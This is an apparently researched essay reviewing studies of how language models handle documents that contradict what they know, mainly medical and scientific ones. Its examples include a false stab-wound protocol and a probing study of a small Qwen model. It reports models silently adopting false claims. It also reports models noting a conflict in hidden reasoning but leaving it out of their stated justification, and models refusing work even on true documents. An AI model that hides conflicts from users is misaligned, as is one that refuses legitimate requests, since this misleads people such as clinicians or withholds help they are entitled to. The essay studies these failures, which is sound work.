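The models chose the document's answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, probably because many of FaithEval's claims are absurd. They accepted the new documents more often than the older passages, and those about psychology most often. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their learned answers more often than the other three models.

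Only about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict, although every prompt contained one. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often, well ahead of the other four models. The models gave the fewest warnings about the psychology documents, which misled them most.

The main failure was *silent adoption*, in which the model follows the document without mentioning the conflict. In *flagged adoption*, which was most noticeable in Gemini and Qwen, the model mentions the conflict but still chooses the document's answer. In all five models, replies that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the learned answer.

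The researchers count flagged adoption, where the model gives the document's answer but mentions the conflict, as a failure to resolve the conflict. It is still much better for the nurse than silent adoption. The prompt also didn't specify whether to answer from the document or from general knowledge, so some users may want the document's letter. Silent adoption is harder to defend, because the model could have mentioned the conflict in a single sentence.

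They also describe silent adoption as a model never registering the conflict, but their measure can't establish that because it covers only the justification. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification. In some silent adoptions, therefore, the model had probably mentioned the conflict in its reasoning and then left it out of the justification. Chat interfaces often hide the reasoning, so the user wouldn't see that mention. Claude, by contrast, mentioned far more conflicts in the justification than in its reasoning.

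Evidence from inside a very small model also suggests that choosing a source and disclosing a conflict are partly separate. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen 0.8B pairs of contradictory documents and told it to describe any disagreement before answering. It did so in only 35.3% of its replies. For example, when one document gave 1996 as the year the first Pokémon game came out and the other gave 1989, the model answered 1989 without mentioning the disagreement.

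Assefa and Cho could tell almost perfectly which document the model was using from its activations in layer 13 while it was producing the answer. Pushing the activations one way raised the share of answers taken from the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 32.2%. The best signal of whether the model would disclose the conflict appeared in layer 17, before the reply began, and was harder to use. Their best intervention made the model mention the conflict in 46 of the 109 cases where it had ignored the instruction to disclose it. Training a model to choose better sources may therefore not make it more open about its choices.

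### Six behaviours in realistic tasks

In the main experiment, the models received the full requests, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each reply on six yes-or-no questions. Four of these apply only after a refusal or only when the model does the task. The examples below are invented for the stab-wound protocol:

| Behaviour | Applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | always | writes the requested protocol |
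| Conflict detection | always | points out that the article's main claim contradicts accepted practice |
| Proposing an alternative | after a refusal | offers to write a protocol for pericardiocentesis |
| Correction | if the model complies | replaces thoracentesis with pericardiocentesis and explains why |
| Explicit attribution | if the model complies | marks which statements come from the article |
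| Preserving the reader's agency | if the model complies | names a guideline against which to check the claim |

GPT-5.4 tended to comply and correct the false claim, with the highest correction rate in all three subjects. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others. When it complied, it was less likely to flag the conflict.

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 had the highest detection rates over all replies, including refusals, so that last result doesn't mean that Sonnet detects fewer errors. Refusals can lower the share of completed tasks that have a warning. Suppose two models each detect the error in 60 of 100 false documents. One completes all 100 tasks and flags the 60 errors, so 60% of its completed tasks have a warning. The other refuses 50 of the tasks in which it detected an error. It completes the remaining 50 and flags the other 10 errors, so only 20% of its completed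 tasks have a warning.

Refusals and corrections also overlap. Luo and colleagues read 74 refusals and found that only nine gave no output at all. About 60% were due to concerns about clinical accuracy. In some, the model offered to draft a corrected version, and in others it corrected the main error and included a revised draft. A user might find such a refusal as helpful as a reply that counts as compliance with correction.

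### Did higher stakes make the models more careful?

Luo and colleagues expected a well-calibrated model to comply less and flag the conflict more often when the stakes were higher, when the document looked more credible, and when the subject was health rather than economics. No model did all of this, though GPT-5.4 and Qwen came closest. Only Sonnet and GPT-5.4 complied less at high stakes, and detection was similar at both levels of stakes.

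The formality of the documents mattered mainly for Sonnet, which complied less as they became more formal, possibly because a longer, more detailed false document gives a model more to object to. Across the models, explicit attribution became rarer with more formal documents, where readers probably need it more.

Two medical studies seem to show the opposite, since official-looking text misled models more easily in both. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to questions that models had answered correctly. The models lost 18.5% of those correct answers when the sentence was a patient's own claim, 65.2% when it was a neutral statement, and 69.5% when it appeared to come from a guideline or another official document. The official source misled models only about four points more than the neutral statement, so most of the difference came from the models discounting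 the patient's claim.

Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a larger gap in a study from *The Lancet Digital Health*. Models accepted misinformation almost 47% of the time when it was in a hospital note and 9% of the time when it was in a Reddit post. But the claims were different too. The Reddit posts contained common health myths, which the models had probably seen debunked in training. The notes were real discharge summaries with one invented recommendation, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, an example given in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*

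Luo and colleagues compared registers more fairly because they kept the false claim the same. But they measured a different outcome, whether a model carried out a writing task. They didn't vary register in their multiple-choice test, so their results don't contradict the medical ones.

Plausibility had a clearer effect than stakes. The five models rated each encyclopedic false document from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (already established). Compliance with high-stakes requests rose from roughly 80% for the least plausible documents to nearly 100% for the most plausible, while detection fell from nearly 100% to about 25%. Sonnet accounted for almost all of the change in compliance, but detection fell in every model.

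This result is partly circular, because the models under test also rated the documents. A model that spots an error will both rate the document as implausible and flag the conflict. Still, some models rated documents as fully plausible even though the documents contradicted answers those models had reliably given. A model can evidently pick the right answer from a list and still miss an error about the same fact in an article.

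### How far to trust the scores

The experiment has only 86 questions, or about 29 per subject. For one model and one subject, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so small differences could easily be due to chance. The multiple-choice test began with at most 25 questions per MMLU-Pro subject, and the accuracy filter removed some of them.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, has the same developer as Sonnet, and the paper reports no comparison of its labels with human ones. The test also used single requests without a system prompt, which contains an operator's standing instructions to a model. Such instructions might help. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, warning three models that the medical context might be false reduced the share of lost answers by 10 to 14 percentage points, though many errors remained.

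The ideal of caution is also open to dispute, because the test rewards a model for flagging more false documents when the stakes are higher. A model that flagged every false document at both levels of stakes would serve readers well but fail, since its detection rate couldn't rise, while a model that flagged 10% at low stakes and 20% at high stakes would pass. It is also debatable whether a model should be more cautious with credible sources. A false document may do more harm if it looks credible, but a well-referenced article is normally more likely to be right than a social-media post.

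Caution also has a drawback, because the models sometimes refused or objected even when the document was true, though they complied much more often and objected much less often than with false documents. Some of these objections may have been justified, since the process that generated the documents could have introduced other errors.

Users also differ in what they want. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025), whose framework informed the six behaviours, found that OpenAI and Anthropic gave users no adequate way to specify how a model should present knowledge and no tools to verify that it had followed their preferences.

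Readers may also miss a model's warning. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, 300 people rated false statements before and after reading a model's reply. The replies answered requests for study resources and averaged about 47 lines, only two or three of which objected to the statement. After an explicit refutation, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 46.7% of the time and German speakers 43.8%. After an indirect objection, the figure was under 29% in both groups. Chinese speakers' ratings improved significantly only after replies that first affirmed the statement and then objected indirectly. A judge would probably have credited many of these replies with detecting the conflict, even though most readers did not conclude that the statement was false.

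### When to refuse, correct or add a note

For the emergency protocol, a visible correction would usually serve the user best. The department wants a protocol that works, and the model knows the right procedure. The model should put the correction at the top and state that the article is wrong. If it replaces the article's procedure without saying so, the department will have a good protocol but may still use the bad article elsewhere.

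Complying and adding a note about the conflict is better when the user needs the document's own content, for example in a translation or a summary for a literature review. It also makes sense when the document may be newer than the model's memory, because an unannounced correction could replace a new guideline with an old one. In that case, the note should identify the disagreement and suggest a source to check.

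Refusing is appropriate when the text would go straight to patients without anyone reading the note, or when the user insists on the false claim after seeing the correction. Even then, the model should offer an accurate alternative.

A rough calculation shows when refusing is better than complying with a note. Let *q* be the probability that the document is wrong, *r* the probability that the reader misses the note, *H* the harm from using the false text, and *B* the value of the model's help if the document is right. Refusing has the lower expected cost if

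*q* · *r* · *H* > (1 − *q*) · *B*.

For the stab-wound protocol, suppose the model is 95% sure that the article is wrong and half of readers would miss a note buried in the reply. Refusing is then better if the harm is more than about a tenth of the value of the help, which it surely is. For a drug guideline issued after the model's training, *q* might be only 20%, and refusing would be better only if the harm were at least eight times the value. If the reply opened with a clear warning, perhaps one reader in ten would miss it, and the threshold would rise to 40 times the value.
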